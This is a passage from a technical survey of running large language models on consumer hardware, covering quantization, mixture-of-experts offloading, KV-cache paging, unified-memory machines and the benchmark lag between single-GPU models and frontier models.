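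Losses varied widely around the 6.9% figure. With NF4, Llama 3.1 70B lost 59% on finding facts in long texts in many languages, while the similarly large Qwen2.5 72B gained 0.6% on the same test. Losses in other languages were up to five times as large as in English. When asked for short biographies, the 16-bit Llama 70B gave an answer without any checkable claim 29% of the time, and the NF4 version did so 52% of the time. Using 8 bits was not always safe either, since one 8-bit version of the same Llama lost 11% on the questions about novels.

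The method of rounding can matter as much as the number of bits. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026) reports a substantial drop for Qwen3-32B after rounding to 4 bits without any correction. Users who download a "4-bit" file should therefore check how it was made and test it on the intended task.

The objection holds for 3-bit files and some 4-bit methods, but a 32B model at 16 bits doesn't fit on a 24 GB card, so someone with that card is choosing between the 32B model at 4 bits and a smaller one at higher precision. Mekala and colleagues compared each model only with its own 16-bit version, so their tests don't show which is better. The methods of moving data on and off the card that Dürrmeier and Lerner recommend might avoid the quality loss altogether.

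### Models trained for low precision

All of these methods round the weights of a finished model. The maker can also use quantization-aware training, which rounds the weights during training in the same way as in the final file, so that the model adapts to the errors.

In April 2025, Google released versions of its open-weight Gemma 3 models made with quantization-aware training (QAT). Yvinec and Culliton (2025), in *Gemma 3 QAT Models*, presented the 27B model as one that people could run on an RTX 3090. Willison (2025) lists its size as falling from 54 GB to 14.1 GB, and the 12B model's from 24 GB to 6.6 GB. Google did the same for Gemma 4 in June 2026, and Android Authority lists five sizes, up to 31B. Google's *Gemma 4 QAT models* offers them in llama.cpp's Q4_0, a file format that volunteers designed, and in a new format for phones.

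OpenAI went further with gpt-oss, its open-weight models of August 2025. It did the last stage of training with most of the weights in a 4-bit format called MXFP4 and released them in that form. In MXFP4, 32 numbers share an 8-bit scale, so each weight takes 4 + 8 ÷ 32 = 4.25 bits. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists 20.9 billion parameters and a 12.8 GiB file for the smaller model, which can run on a system with 16 GB of memory. At 16 bits per weight, that model would take about 42 GB. The larger model has 116.8 billion parameters, takes 60.8 GiB and fits on one 80 GB card. OpenAI didn't publish a 16-bit original, so nobody outside the company can measure how much the rounding reduced the models' quality.

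Researchers have since used MXFP4, a 4-bit format, for training as well. *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* (2026) compares 4-bit and 16-bit training runs of the same length for a model with the gpt-oss-20b design. The 4-bit run ended with an error score of 3.335 on unseen text, and the 16-bit run with 3.328. The 4-bit run needed 5% more steps to reach a set target.

Such training also changes the answer to the equal-memory question. *Compute-Optimal Quantization-Aware Training* (2025) found that for a fixed amount of memory, the best number of bits per weight falls as the maker uses more computation for training. For 8 GB of weights, the memory of an entry-level card, *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) estimates that 2 bits per weight is best if the possible values are evenly spaced, and 1 bit if a clustering method picks them. At 2 bits, 8 GB holds roughly 32 billion parameters, and at 1 bit roughly 64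 billion. Home users can't get these results by compressing an existing model, because they depend on how the maker trained it. Google's laptop-sized Gemma files and OpenAI's gpt-oss both use a little over 4 bits.

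## 2025 and 2026: running models larger than the card's memory

Even at 4 bits per weight, the largest open-weight models are far too big for one consumer card. DeepSeek-R1 takes about 404 GB in the Q4_K_M format, while the RTX 5090 has 32 GB of memory. People still began running such models on their own machines in 2025, because most of the new large models were mixtures of experts. A computer has to store all of a mixture-of-experts model but reads only a small part of it for each token.

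### How a mixture of experts works

Each layer of a language model applies attention and then a feed-forward network, which holds most of the weights. In a dense model, every token goes through the whole feed-forward network. A mixture-of-experts model replaces that network with many smaller ones, called experts. A small table of weights, the gate, scores the experts for each token. The layer then runs only the few with the highest scores and adds up their outputs, giving more weight to the higher-scoring experts.

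According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, each of the 36 layers in gpt-oss-120b has 128 experts, and each token uses four of them. The experts hold 114.7 billion of the model's 116.8 billion parameters. So the two quantities that matter for a home computer come apart:

parameters stored = always-used parameters + all expert parameters

parameters read per token = always-used parameters + expert parameters × (experts chosen ÷ experts per layer)

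gpt-oss-120b has about 114.7 billion parameters in its experts, but it uses only 4 of the 128 experts in each layer for a given token, or about 3.6 billion parameters. Attention and the table that turns the result into a token add 1.5 billion, for a total of 5.1 billion. At 4 bits per parameter, the model occupies about 58 GB, but the computer reads only about 2.6 GB per token. Ordinary system RAM at 80 GB per second could therefore support about 30 tokens per second, compared with 1.4 for a dense model of the same size.

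The real file is a little less favourable. At OpenAI's 4.25 bits per weight, the experts take 61 GB, and the published size of 65 GB implies that the other 2.1 billion parameters are still at 16 bits. Each token then needs about 1.9 GB of expert weights and 3.1 GB of everything else. If all 5 GB came from system RAM, the maximum speed would be 16 tokens per second. But the 3.1 GB that every token uses fits on almost any card, and moving it there leaves only 1.9 GB per token to read from system RAM.

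### Keeping the experts in system RAM

Programs such as llama.cpp can split the model this way. They load the attention weights, the gates and the KV cache into VRAM and keep the experts in system RAM. For each new token, the GPU computes a layer's attention and the gate picks the experts. The GPU sends the token's list of numbers to the CPU, which multiplies it by the chosen experts. The result goes back to the GPU, which starts the next layer.

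Very little data crosses the PCIe connection this way. In gpt-oss-120b, the list that represents a token has 2,880 numbers, or about 6 KB at 16 bits, while the four experts that process it take up 53 MB. Sending the experts to the GPU instead would move thousands of times as much data.

The KV cache is also small in this model because every second layer looks back only 128 tokens. If the software uses this to save memory, the cache takes about 4.8 GB at the full context of 131,072 tokens. The cache fits on a 12 GB card together with the 4.2 GB of attention weights and other tables. A larger card can also hold the experts of some layers, at 1.7 GB per layer. A 24 GB card has room for the experts of about 9 of the 36 layers.

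With the part of the model used for every token on an RTX 4090 and all the experts in 80 GB/s system RAM, reading the weights for each token takes about 3 milliseconds on the card and 24 in RAM, which limits speed to at most 37 tokens per second. Reading from RAM takes most of the time, as it does for any model that overflows the card, so faster RAM helps more than a faster card.

### Measured speeds

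*GPT-OSS 120B* (Witt, 2025) compares the older method of moving whole layers to system RAM with moving only the experts. With the second method, the speed of gpt-oss-120b rose from 0.9 to about 1.6 tokens per second on an RTX 3090 with 64 GB of DDR4 memory, and from 3.4 to between 8 and 10 on an RTX 5090. The 5090 comparison is hard to interpret because Witt lists the same settings for both runs.

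The RTX 3090 result is also far below what the hardware should allow. A forum user quoted on klotz's bookmark page reported about 15 tokens per second with the same card and the same type and amount of RAM. That user kept the experts of 24 layers in RAM and those of the other 12 on the card, which nearly filled both memories. The card had room for more than nine layers because the context was only 32,768 tokens. Something other than the method probably slowed Witt's machine.

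Much larger models need much more RAM. *KTransformers* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2025) puts 17 billion of DeepSeek-V3's parameters on a GPU and the other 654 billion in system RAM. In each layer, every token uses one shared expert and a gate picks 8 of the 256 others, so a token needs about 20 billion of the parameters in RAM. One of the GPUs tested was a 16 GB RTX 4080, but it was in a server with two Intel Xeon processors and 1 TB of RAM for each.

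In tests, the CPU was busy 74% of the time and the GPU 28%, because the CPU had to finish each layer's experts before the GPU could start the next layer's attention. A technique called expert deferral reduces this waiting by running only the highest-scoring experts immediately. The CPU works on the others while the GPU does the next layer's attention, and the software adds their results one layer late. This made DeepSeek-V3 a third faster. Deferring six of the eight experts lowered its average score on a set of benchmarks by 0.5%, while leaving those six out altogether lowered it by 13.3%.

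*Achieving Cloud-Grade SLOs for Local Mixture-of-Experts Inference* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports 28 tokens per second with DeepSeek-R1 in Q4_K_M, compared with 22 for KTransformers on the same machine, and 21.5 with the original 8-bit weights. The machine had one or two RTX 5090s, but also two AMD server processors and 1.15 TB of RAM with a theoretical bandwidth of 1,228 GB per second, about fifteen times that of an ordinary desktop. An ordinary desktop can't hold this model in RAM, and if it could, it would generate at most 6 or 7 tokens per second.

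Mixtures of experts are also useful when they fit on the card. *Benchmarking Qwen 3.6 35B MoE (3B active) on an RTX 3090* (2026) reports just over 120 tokens per second for a 4-bit model with 35 billion parameters held entirely in the card's 24 GB. A dense model of that size would take about 20 GB and could generate at most 47 tokens per second on the same card.

### Other programs on the same computer

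A home computer's CPU also has other work to do. Zhong, Wang and Chen (2026), in *APTO*, ran Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, on a PC with a 16 GB RTX 5080, a 24-core Intel processor and 96 GB of RAM while the PC was compiling software. Each token took 3.6 times as long with KTransformers and 2.6 times as long with a method that predicts in advance how to divide the work.

This matters for coding agents, programs in which a language model writes code and then runs tools to test it. When Zhong and colleagues replayed recorded sessions with four such agents, CPU use jumped from 2% to 96% in under a second. In the slowest 1% of cases, an expert took at least 5.7 times as long as on an idle machine.

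The program Apto divides work between the CPU and GPU as it runs. It puts the experts a layer needs in a queue, ordered by how well they suit the GPU, and the two processors take them from opposite ends. If the CPU slows down, it takes fewer experts and the GPU copies more of them over PCIe. When only one expert remains, both work on it and the program uses whichever result arrives first. On average, Apto generated text 1.5 times as fast as existing methods when it had the PC to itself, and 3.5 times as fast when other programs were running.

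System RAM bandwidth limits what this kind of scheduling can achieve. On the test PC, the CPU could process experts at 51.7 GiB per second and the PCIe connection could load them at 51.4 GiB per second. Together, these rates slightly exceed the 98 GiB per second that the RAM could deliver, so no bandwidth is left when both paths are busy.

### Why long prompts stay slow

A model selects experts separately for each token in a prompt, so a long prompt uses nearly all of them. If gpt-oss-120b selected experts at random, a 100-token prompt would leave about 4% of a layer's experts unused, and a 200-token prompt would leave fewer than 0.2% unused. AMD describes similarly broad use of experts when gpt-oss-20b processes long prompts on AMD laptop chips.

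Long prompts are slow mainly because the CPU has to do the experts' arithmetic for every token, and CPUs do far less arithmetic per second than GPUs. Reading all the experts matters less, since the computer does it only once for the whole prompt. At two operations per parameter, each token in DeepSeek-V3 needs about 41 billion operations from the experts, and 8,192 tokens need about 330 trillion. Chen and colleagues reached 21 trillion operations per second on their server, using special matrix instructions that Intel's desktop chips don't have. At that rate the experts alone take 16 seconds. Wang and colleagues put the whole wait at about 20 seconds for a prompt of that length, and estimate 100 seconds for 32,000 tokens.

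For long prompts, copying the experts to the GPU works better, because one copy serves thousands of tokens. Wang and colleagues load the experts into a buffer in VRAM one layer at a time, while the GPU works on those already loaded. The method processed 1,200 prompt tokens per second on one RTX 5090, so a 32,000-token prompt took less than 30 seconds. It doesn't help with short prompts, because the roughly 670 GB of 8-bit weights always take at least 10 seconds to cross the PCIe connection at 64 GB per second. The experts of gpt-oss-120b would take only about one second to transfer.

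The method also works on a 6 GB card from 2011. *A 35B Hybrid-Attention Mixture-of-Experts Model on a 6GB 2011 GPU* (2026) describes a program that sends the experts to the card to process the prompt, then generates the answer on the CPU alone.

Home users still have to wait for long prompts. In Witt's tests, a prompt of about 5,500 tokens took 22 seconds to process on the RTX 3090 and about 13 on the RTX 5090. In an ordinary chat, the software keeps the KV cache, so it only has to process each new message. An agent that opens one large file after another is delayed by each file, and its cache keeps growing.

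### Paging the KV cache

KVMem, a system released in September 2026, keeps most of that cache off the card. Chai, Wang and colleagues (2026, *KVMEM*) borrowed the idea from virtual memory, which operating systems use to move idle data to disk. KVMem brings back only the parts of the cache that look relevant, whereas Dürrmeier and Lerner's proposal to move the cache on and off the card would still have the model consult all of it.

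As the model reads text, KVMem divides the cache into blocks of 32 tokens and copies them to system RAM, then to a solid-state drive when RAM fills up. It also stores the average of each block's keys in each layer and head. At the start of each step in an agent's work, it compares the new request with these averages, much as attention compares a token with earlier ones. It then loads the best-matching blocks into VRAM and adjusts their keys, which encode each token's position in the text, to match their new positions. The model reads the request again with those blocks in VRAM and writes its answer.

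Chai and colleagues tested how much text fits on a laptop with a 24 GB RTX 5090 Laptop GPU and 32 GB of RAM. They used 4-bit versions of Alibaba's 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.8 models and stored the cache in 8 bits.

| Program | Tokens in view at once | Tokens it can search |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM | about 10,000 | – |
| llama.cpp | about 80,000 | – |
| KVMem | about 80,000 | 1 million |

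vLLM's figure is low partly because its developers designed it for servers with many users. This model's cache takes about 34 GiB for a million tokens, more than the card's entire memory, and under 3 GiB for 80,000. KVMem generated about 50 tokens per second with the full million stored. On a workstation with a 96 GB card, the wait for the first token rose only from 0.4 seconds with 256,000 stored tokens to 1.6 seconds with 10 million.

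The usual alternative is compaction, in which the model replaces older text with a summary. This loses details that may matter later, and writing the summary takes time. On LongMemEval-S, a test of questions about long conversations, KVMem answered 85.6% correctly, compared with 45.6% for compaction and 86.6% for the same model given the whole conversation. Adding a text search to compaction raised its score to 86.2%, but the wait before each answer was 27 seconds instead of half a second.

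KVMem's workspace holds a million tokens, but the model can use at most 80,000 of them at a time on the laptop, so it can miss anything that KVMem fails to retrieve. It may also be unable to answer questions that depend on the whole text at once. The old blocks don't exactly match what the model would compute if it processed the selected text afresh, because it first processed them in a different context. On AgentLongBench, a test of long agent sessions, KVMem completed 61% of tasks when the history was under 256,000 tokens and 50% at a million, which was still better than the 42% for compaction with text search.

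Chai and colleagues measured answer quality on the 96 GB workstation card, with 8-bit weights. On the laptop, with 4-bit weights, they measured only capacity and speed, so answer quality there is uncertain. On real programming tasks, KVMem succeeded in 31 of 64 attempts and compaction in 28, a difference that could easily be due to chance. KVMem more clearly saved time, cutting the time spent reading prompts by 55%.

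### A clinical model with no GPU

In *Capacity over TFLOPS* (October 2026), Yune, Majeed and Balan argue for running models without a graphics card. Clinics want to keep patient records on their own computers, and the researchers argue that the models such a computer can run depend on its system RAM, not its GPU. They tested Gemma 2 27B, a dense Google model from 2024, as a stand-in for a medical model of the same size. The Gemma file is 16.65 GB in Q4_K_M quantization.

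| | Desktop, AMD Ryzen 5 | Mobile workstation, Intel Xeon |
|---|---|---|
| System RAM | 67 GB | 34 GB |
| VRAM on its graphics card | 6 GB | 4 GB |
| Peak RAM used | 25.0 GB | 20.4 GB |
| Wait for the first token | 18 s | 85 s |
| Writing speed | 2.4 tokens/s | 0.6 tokens/s |

The model fitted easily on both machines but ran very slowly. A 300-word summary, or about 400 tokens, would take just over three minutes on the desktop and more than twelve on the workstation. In an eight-hour night, the desktop could write about 150 summaries and the workstation about 40. Yune and colleagues describe this as "overnight-batch" speed, suitable for routine summaries but not for conversation.

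Their claim about capacity holds for the two machines they tested. They calculated, correctly, that the whole model wouldn't fit on the graphics cards, without trying to run it there. But llama.cpp, which they used, can put some of the layers on a small card and the rest in RAM, and they left that option out.

The claim is weaker for consumer hardware in general. The study assumes that consumer cards have at most 16 GB, but an RTX 3090 has 24 GB and could hold this model and generate at most about 56 tokens per second. The results also show that memory speed matters as well as capacity. At 2.4 tokens per second, the desktop was reading about 39 GB of weights per second, probably most of what its memory could deliver. More RAM of the same speed would have allowed a larger model, but that model would have run even more slowly.

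A mixture-of-experts model would have suited these machines much better. With 3 billion active parameters, like the Qwen model above, the same desktop would read less than 2 GB per token at 4 bits, so it could in principle write about 20 tokens per second. Yune and colleagues used invented patient records and did not test whether the answers were medically sound, so their study is evidence only about memory and speed.

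### Machines with unified memory

In a machine with unified memory, the GPU can use most of a large shared pool directly, so no data has to cross a PCIe connection. The pool is usually faster than a desktop's system RAM and slower than the VRAM on a large card.

AMD's Ryzen AI Max+ 395, a processor for laptops and small desktops, supports up to 128 GB of memory on a 256-bit bus at 8 Gbps per pin, which gives a bandwidth of 256 GB per second. NVIDIA's DGX Spark, a small desktop computer for AI developers, has 128 GB at 273 GB per second. Apple's M3 Ultra supported up to 512 GB at launch, at 819 GB per second.

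The *Local Hardware and Model Bounds Database* lists complete machines for under $3,000 in 2026 with 128 GB of memory from AMD, 64 GB from Apple and 24 GB from NVIDIA. Between $3,000 and $5,000, both AMD and NVIDIA offer 128 GB. The 512 GB Mac Studio cost between $5,000 and $10,000 in 2025, but Apple has since changed the options.

Users have tested several of these machines with gpt-oss-120b, which needs about 5 GB per token when all of it comes from one pool.

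| Machine | Bandwidth | Ceiling | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryzen AI Max+ 395 | 256 GB/s | 51 tokens/s | 33 tokens/s |
| DGX Spark | 273 GB/s | 55 tokens/s | 41 tokens/s |
| RTX 4080 (16 GB), rest in system RAM | 717 GB/s on the card | about 20 tokens/s | 12 tokens/s |

The AMD figure comes from a thread on computer maker Framework's forum, *Will the AI Max+ 395 (128GB) be able to run gpt-oss-120b?*, and the other two come from *NVIDIA DGX Spark vs Mac Studio vs RTX-4080* (2025). The latter also reports tests of a Mac Studio, whose speed fell from 34 tokens per second to 6. The RTX 4080's ceiling assumes a system RAM bandwidth of 80 GB/s.

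On this model, the DGX Spark was more than three times as fast as the computer with the RTX 4080, although the card's memory has 2.6 times the bandwidth of the Spark's. Ollama, the program used in that test, put 78% of the model in system RAM as whole layers. Keeping all the attention layers on the card would probably have narrowed the gap.

The order reverses for a model that fits on the card. A dense 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits takes about 17 GB, so it could generate at most 15 tokens per second on the Ryzen AI Max, 55 on an RTX 3090 and 105 on an RTX 5090. People who mainly use dense models of up to about 30 billion parameters are therefore better off with a card that has a lot of memory, while those who want mixture-of-experts models with 100 billion or more parameters get more from unified memory.

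The machines also differ in how fast they read prompts, which depends on arithmetic speed. Classmethod cites a community estimate that the DGX Spark does about 2.4 times as many 16-bit operations per second as the M3 Ultra, so the Spark should start its answers sooner. The M3 Ultra has three times the Spark's bandwidth, so it should write them faster. Load times also differed when a user compared the two 128 GB machines in *DGX Spark vs. Strix Halo* (Strix Halo is AMD's code name for the Ryzen AI Max), with gpt-oss-120b taking 100 seconds to load on the Spark and 22 on the AMD machine.

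NVIDIA is now bringing the same idea to ordinary Windows laptops and small desktops with the RTX Spark, a chip that combines a processor and GPU. NVIDIA's *What teams buy when local inference outgrows dev-machine memory* (2026) advertises up to 128 GB of unified memory and a quadrillion 4-bit operations per second. It doesn't state the memory bandwidth, which is the more important figure for generating text.

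### Several cards in one computer

The other way to get more fast memory is to add more cards. Two 24 GB cards don't work as one 48 GB card, because each GPU can read only its own VRAM at full speed. According to the database above, a program may not be able to use the combined memory as one pool.

Software can split a language model across two cards by putting the first half of the layers on one and the second half on the other, each with its own part of the KV cache. For each token, the first card runs its layers and passes a few kilobytes to the second, so the speed of the link between them hardly matters. The second card doubles the memory but not a single user's speed, because the cards take turns. The 40 GB model that one RTX 4090 could run at only 4.5 tokens per second, with 16 GB of it in system RAM, can reach at most 25 tokens per second on two 4090s. Three RTX 3090s have enough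 memory for gpt-oss-120b and its full context.

Cards can also split each layer and work on it at the same time, but then they have to exchange results in every layer. Wang and colleagues did this with two RTX 5090s to process long prompts. With the standard method, the exchanges took about 31% of the time because the cards had no direct link to each other. After the researchers roughly halved the amount of data exchanged, two cards processed prompts 1.64 times as fast as one.

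Linking several computers is harder, since the network between them is much slower than PCIe. In a test quoted in the Framework forum thread, one Ryzen AI Max machine ran gpt-oss-120b at 33 tokens per second, while a cluster of four ran it at 24.

A computer with several cards also needs a large case, a motherboard with enough slots and a strong power supply. NVIDIA rates the RTX 3090 at 350 watts and the RTX 5090 at 575, so three RTX 3090s or two RTX 5090s can draw more than 1,000 watts, although cards that take turns working use less on average. The Ryzen AI Max machine in the same forum test drew 98 watts while running gpt-oss-120b, and Classmethod lists 135 to 140 watts for the DGX Spark with a large model.

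## 2025 and 2026: how far the best model on one card trails the frontier

Offloading and unified memory let people run very large models at home, but the simplest set-up is still a model that fits entirely on one graphics card. Such models are weaker than the frontier models of their day. One way to measure the gap is to count the months between the release of a frontier model and the release of a matching model that fits on a gaming card.

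### Epoch AI's estimate

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found in 2025 that the best model on one consumer card trails the frontier by an average of 6 to 12 months. To make the comparison, it first worked out the largest model that fits on NVIDIA's top gaming card.

The group assumed 0.54 bytes per parameter (about 4.3 bits), 6.6 GiB of cache for a text of 8,000 tokens, and 2 GiB of overhead. A 27-billion-parameter model then needs 13.6 + 6.6 + 2.0 = 22.2 GiB, which just fits on an RTX 4090. The group limited models to 28 billion parameters for that card and 40 billion for the RTX 5090.

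Both limits are probably too low. The group took the RTX 4090's 24 GB to mean 24 billion bytes, or 22.4 GiB, but the card has 24 GiB. The group's cache figure is also several times what recent models need. Qwen3-32B needs only 1 GiB for 8,192 tokens at the 8 bits the study assumed. With those two corrections, an RTX 4090 could hold about 40 billion parameters. A higher limit lets in more models, so the lag would have been shorter or the same.

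For each of four measures, the group picked the best small open model and the best frontier model at each date and fitted a straight line to each series. The lag is the average distance in months between the two lines.

| Measure | What it tests | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science questions | 7.4 months |
| MMLU-Pro | hard multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 7.3 months |
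| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | a combined score from several tests | 6.3 months |
| LMArena | votes by users who compare two unnamed models' answers | 12.4 months |

The index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, then included both GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, so the first three measures overlap. The only independent one, the user vote, gave the longest lag. In LMArena's chess-style Elo ratings, which are based on these votes, small open models gained 125 points a year and frontier models 80, so the gap was closing.

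### A worked case

The lag of a single model is easier to check:

lag = the model's release date − the date when a frontier model first reached its score

Alibaba released an updated Qwen3 30B-A3B on 29 July 2025. It is a mixture of experts with about 31 billion parameters, which take some 19 GB in the Q4_K_M format. The study's data place it between these frontier models:

| Measure | Qwen3 30B-A3B | Best frontier model below it | First frontier model above it | Lag |
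|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 71 | o1-mini, 62 (September 2024) | o1, 75 (December 2024) | 8 to 11 months |
| MMLU-Pro | 81 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 77 (October 2024) | o1, 84 (December 2024) | 8 to 9 months |
| Intelligence Index | 53 | o1, 52 (December 2024) | o3-mini at its high setting, 55 (January 2025) | 6 to 8 months |
| LMArena | 1,382 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1,367 (October 2024) | o1, 1,398 (December 2024) | 8 to 9 months |

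On every measure, a home user with a 24 GB card could run a model roughly level with o1, OpenAI's first full reasoning model, about eight months after its release, but the frontier had advanced by then. GPT-5 came out eight days after the Qwen model and scored 69 on the index. Its LMArena rating was 79 points higher than the Qwen model's, which means users would prefer its answer about 61% of the time.

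### Does the lag hold up outside the benchmarks?

Epoch AI warned that makers of small open models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be longer. Some scores in its own data look suspicious. Every frontier model in the data scored at least as high on MMLU-Pro as on GPQA Diamond, but Tencent's Hunyuan-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model from August 2025, scored 61 on GPQA Diamond and only 52 on MMLU-Pro. It trailed the frontier by 11 months on GPQA Diamond and by at least 17 months on MMLU-Pro. Hunyuan-4B was not among the leading small models, so it hardly affects the averages, but the difference suggests how much a single test can overstate a model's ability.

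In April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) reported that Qwen3.5 27B matched GPT-5 at its medium setting, with 42 on the index. On the company's test of factual recall, which penalises wrong answers, the Qwen model scored −42 and GPT-5 −10. Alibaba's larger Qwen3.5, with 397 billion parameters, scored −30. A model that fits on one card has less room in its weights to store facts, so someone who asks it for names and dates will notice a bigger gap than the one on the index.

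Lower precision is a smaller problem. The study assumed 4-bit weights when it decided which models fit, but took most of its scores from Artificial Analysis. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop*, which uses the same company's index, notes that the index scores are for the full-precision versions that hosting companies run. The frontier's index score rose from 52 to 69 in the eight months between o1 and GPT-5, or about two points a month, so each point lost to rounding adds about half a month to the lag. In Kurt's tests, the average loss at Q4_K_M was well under one point. Mekala and colleagues found that the loss can be much larger on long texts.

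The four measures of 2025 also contained little agent work. In the April comparison, Qwen3.5 27B beat GPT-5 at its medium setting on agent tasks, 55 to 46. But agent work takes a lot of text, which makes it slow on a home card. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* reports that the model, released in August 2026, wrote 128 million tokens to complete the current index and took almost 29 minutes per task on a hosted service. An RTX 5090 laptop generating 50 tokens per second, the speed that Chai and colleagues measured, would need about a month to write that much.

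The study also priced the RTX 5090 at under $2,500, which the memory shortage of 2026 has made out of date.

### Open models of any size

Epoch AI also measures the lag for open-weight models of any size, using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. In October 2025 the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Luke Emberson and Jack Edwards repeated the analysis for January to May 2026 and found a lag of four months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

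For the 2026 figure, Epoch AI took the best open model on each day and looked for the latest date on which no closed model was significantly better, so an open model that scored slightly lower could still count as a match. It calculates that the lag would be six months if the open model had to score strictly higher. The group adds that the true gap may be even larger, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and companies sometimes hold back their best models.

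This lag is the time until anyone can download a model as good as a given frontier model, even if they don't have the hardware to run it. GLM-5.2, one of the best open models of mid-2026, has about 750 billion parameters. In Q4_K_M it would take about 460 GB, more than thirteen RTX 5090s can hold. A university or a hosting company can use it soon after release, while someone with one gaming card has to wait for a smaller model of the same quality. Models that fit on one card are a subset of all open models, so on any single measure their lag can't be shorter than the lag for open models as a whole.

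The difference between the two lags isn't a clean estimate of what a small card costs its owner, because the studies used different measures and different definitions of catching up. The scores on a single index compare more directly:

| | April 2026 | July and August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Best closed model | 57 | 63 |
| Best open-weight model of any size | 51 | 57 |
| Best model that fits on one card | 42 | 52 |

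The April scores come from the comparison above. *Four frontier launches in eight days* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) lists Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 at 57 in July, and Artificial Analysis (2026) had Claude Opus 5 at 63 in August. Artificial Analysis changed its tests in June, so scores in the two columns aren't exactly comparable. In both columns, the best open model was six points behind the best closed one. The best single-card model was nine points behind the best open one in April and five behind in summer.

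*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) found that open models are catching up faster. It divides the history of language models into periods of early scaling, reasoning and agents. In each period, open models took half as long as in the previous one to match the closed model that started it. In the agent period, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. This is consistent with the slight widening of the gap from three to four months, because the study timed how long open models took to match the first model of each period, while closed companies kept releasing better ones. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues still prefer Claude Fable 5 for their own work, although Kimi K3 scores higher on their tests.

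### The best models for 16, 24 and 32 GB

Artificial Analysis ranks open-weight models with 4 to 40 billion parameters on its Progress Index, which estimates each model's ability from all the company's tests combined. The scores below are from its *Vergleich kleiner KI-Modelle mit offenen Gewichten (4B-40B)* as of early December 2026. The sizes assume 4.89 bits per weight, and the last column sets aside 2 GiB for working space.

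| Model | Parameters | Used per token | Size | Score | Smallest card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen4 35B A3B (Alibaba) | 35 billion | 3 billion | 21.4 GB | 300 | 24 GB |
| Inkling 2 Mini (Thinking Machines) | 26 billion | 5.4 billion | 15.9 GB | 300 | 24 GB |
| Nanbeige4.3-33B (Nanbeige) | 33 billion | all | 20.2 GB | 299 | 24 GB |
| MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B (OpenBMB) | 15 billion | 2.8 billion | 9.2 GB | 264 | 12 GB |
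| K2 Horizon 7B (Institute of Foundation Models) | 7 billion | all | 4.3 GB | 256 | 8 GB |

The top three and Qwen3.8 27B, which ranked just below them, are effectively tied. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* listed Qwen3.8 27B at 303 and Nanbeige4.3-33B at 306 in a snapshot from 20 November, so scores can move by several points in two weeks.

On a 16 GB card, MiniCPM5-15B fits with plenty of room for text. The models with 26 or 27 billion parameters fit only at close to 4 bits per weight and leave little space for the cache. The owner could also run Qwen4 35B A3B with some of its experts in system RAM.

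A 24 GB card can hold any of the leaders. A 32 GB card holds the same models, with longer texts or more bits per weight, but no higher-scoring one from this ranking. Going from 16 to 24 GB raises the best score by about 36 points. For comparison, turning off Qwen3.8 27B's reasoning lowered its score by 41 points in November, to 262.

K2 Horizon 7B also scored slightly higher than Google's Gemma 4 31B, which came out in April and has more than four times as many parameters. Small models have improved quickly, but this result may also reflect tuning to the tests.

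### The lag in late 2026

Qwen3.8 27B scored 52 on the Intelligence Index in August 2026, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and one point behind GLM-5.2 (Willison, 2026, *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*). Luna was only about a month old, but it was the smallest of three GPT-5.6 models, and other closed models had reached that level earlier.

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, looked for the first closed model to match each leading open one. The match for GLM-5.2 was GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released on 5 March 2026. Qwen3.8 27B scored one point lower than GLM-5.2, so its match is GPT-5.4 or a model from slightly earlier. That puts its lag at five to six months on release, at the short end of the range from 2025.

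By early December the lag had grown to about nine months, because no model that fits on one card had clearly passed Qwen3.8 27B and GPT-5.4 was nine months old. This counts the lag day by day, as Emberson and Edwards did for open models of any size.

Other measures give longer lags. Gemma 4 31B came out on 2 April 2026 and fits on a 24 GB card:

| Measure | Gemma 4 31B | Comparable frontier model | Lag |
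|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index (April 2026 version) | 39 | GPT-5 at its low setting, 39 (August 2025) | at least 8 months |
| LMArena | 1,451 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1,458 (March 2025) | 12 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 144 | between o1, 142.8 (December 2024), and o3, 147.3 (April 2025) | 12 to 16 months |

Gemma 4's LMArena rating comes from Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4* and Gemini's from the 2025 data. Ratings shift when new models join, so the two may not be strictly comparable. The ECI score comes from Epoch AI's *Qwen 3.5 Flash (hosted 35B-A3B)*, which lists it for Google's open model of that date. The lag on the ECI would be shorter if near misses counted as matches. Gemma 4 still trails by about a year in user votes and on the broadest index, but by less on the Intelligence Index.

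Newer tests may widen the gap again. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced its index with a fifth version made up of nine harder tests, mostly of agent work, which include neither GPQA Diamond nor MMLU-Pro. Qwen3.8 27B scored 52 on the old version and 20 on the new one, though the company reports a median of only 11 for open models of its size class. On the company's separate indexes for six professional fields, Claude Opus 5.5 scored between 58 and 65 in early November. The scales differ, but these results suggest that the harder tests lower the scores of the best closed models much less than those of a 27-billion-parameter model.

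### Why models of the same size got better

Card memory grew by a third between the RTX 4090 and the RTX 5090, so most of the improvement in what fits on a card came from the models. Three models in the 2025 data have the same 33 billion parameters and take up the same memory:

| Model | Released | GPQA Diamond | Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|---|
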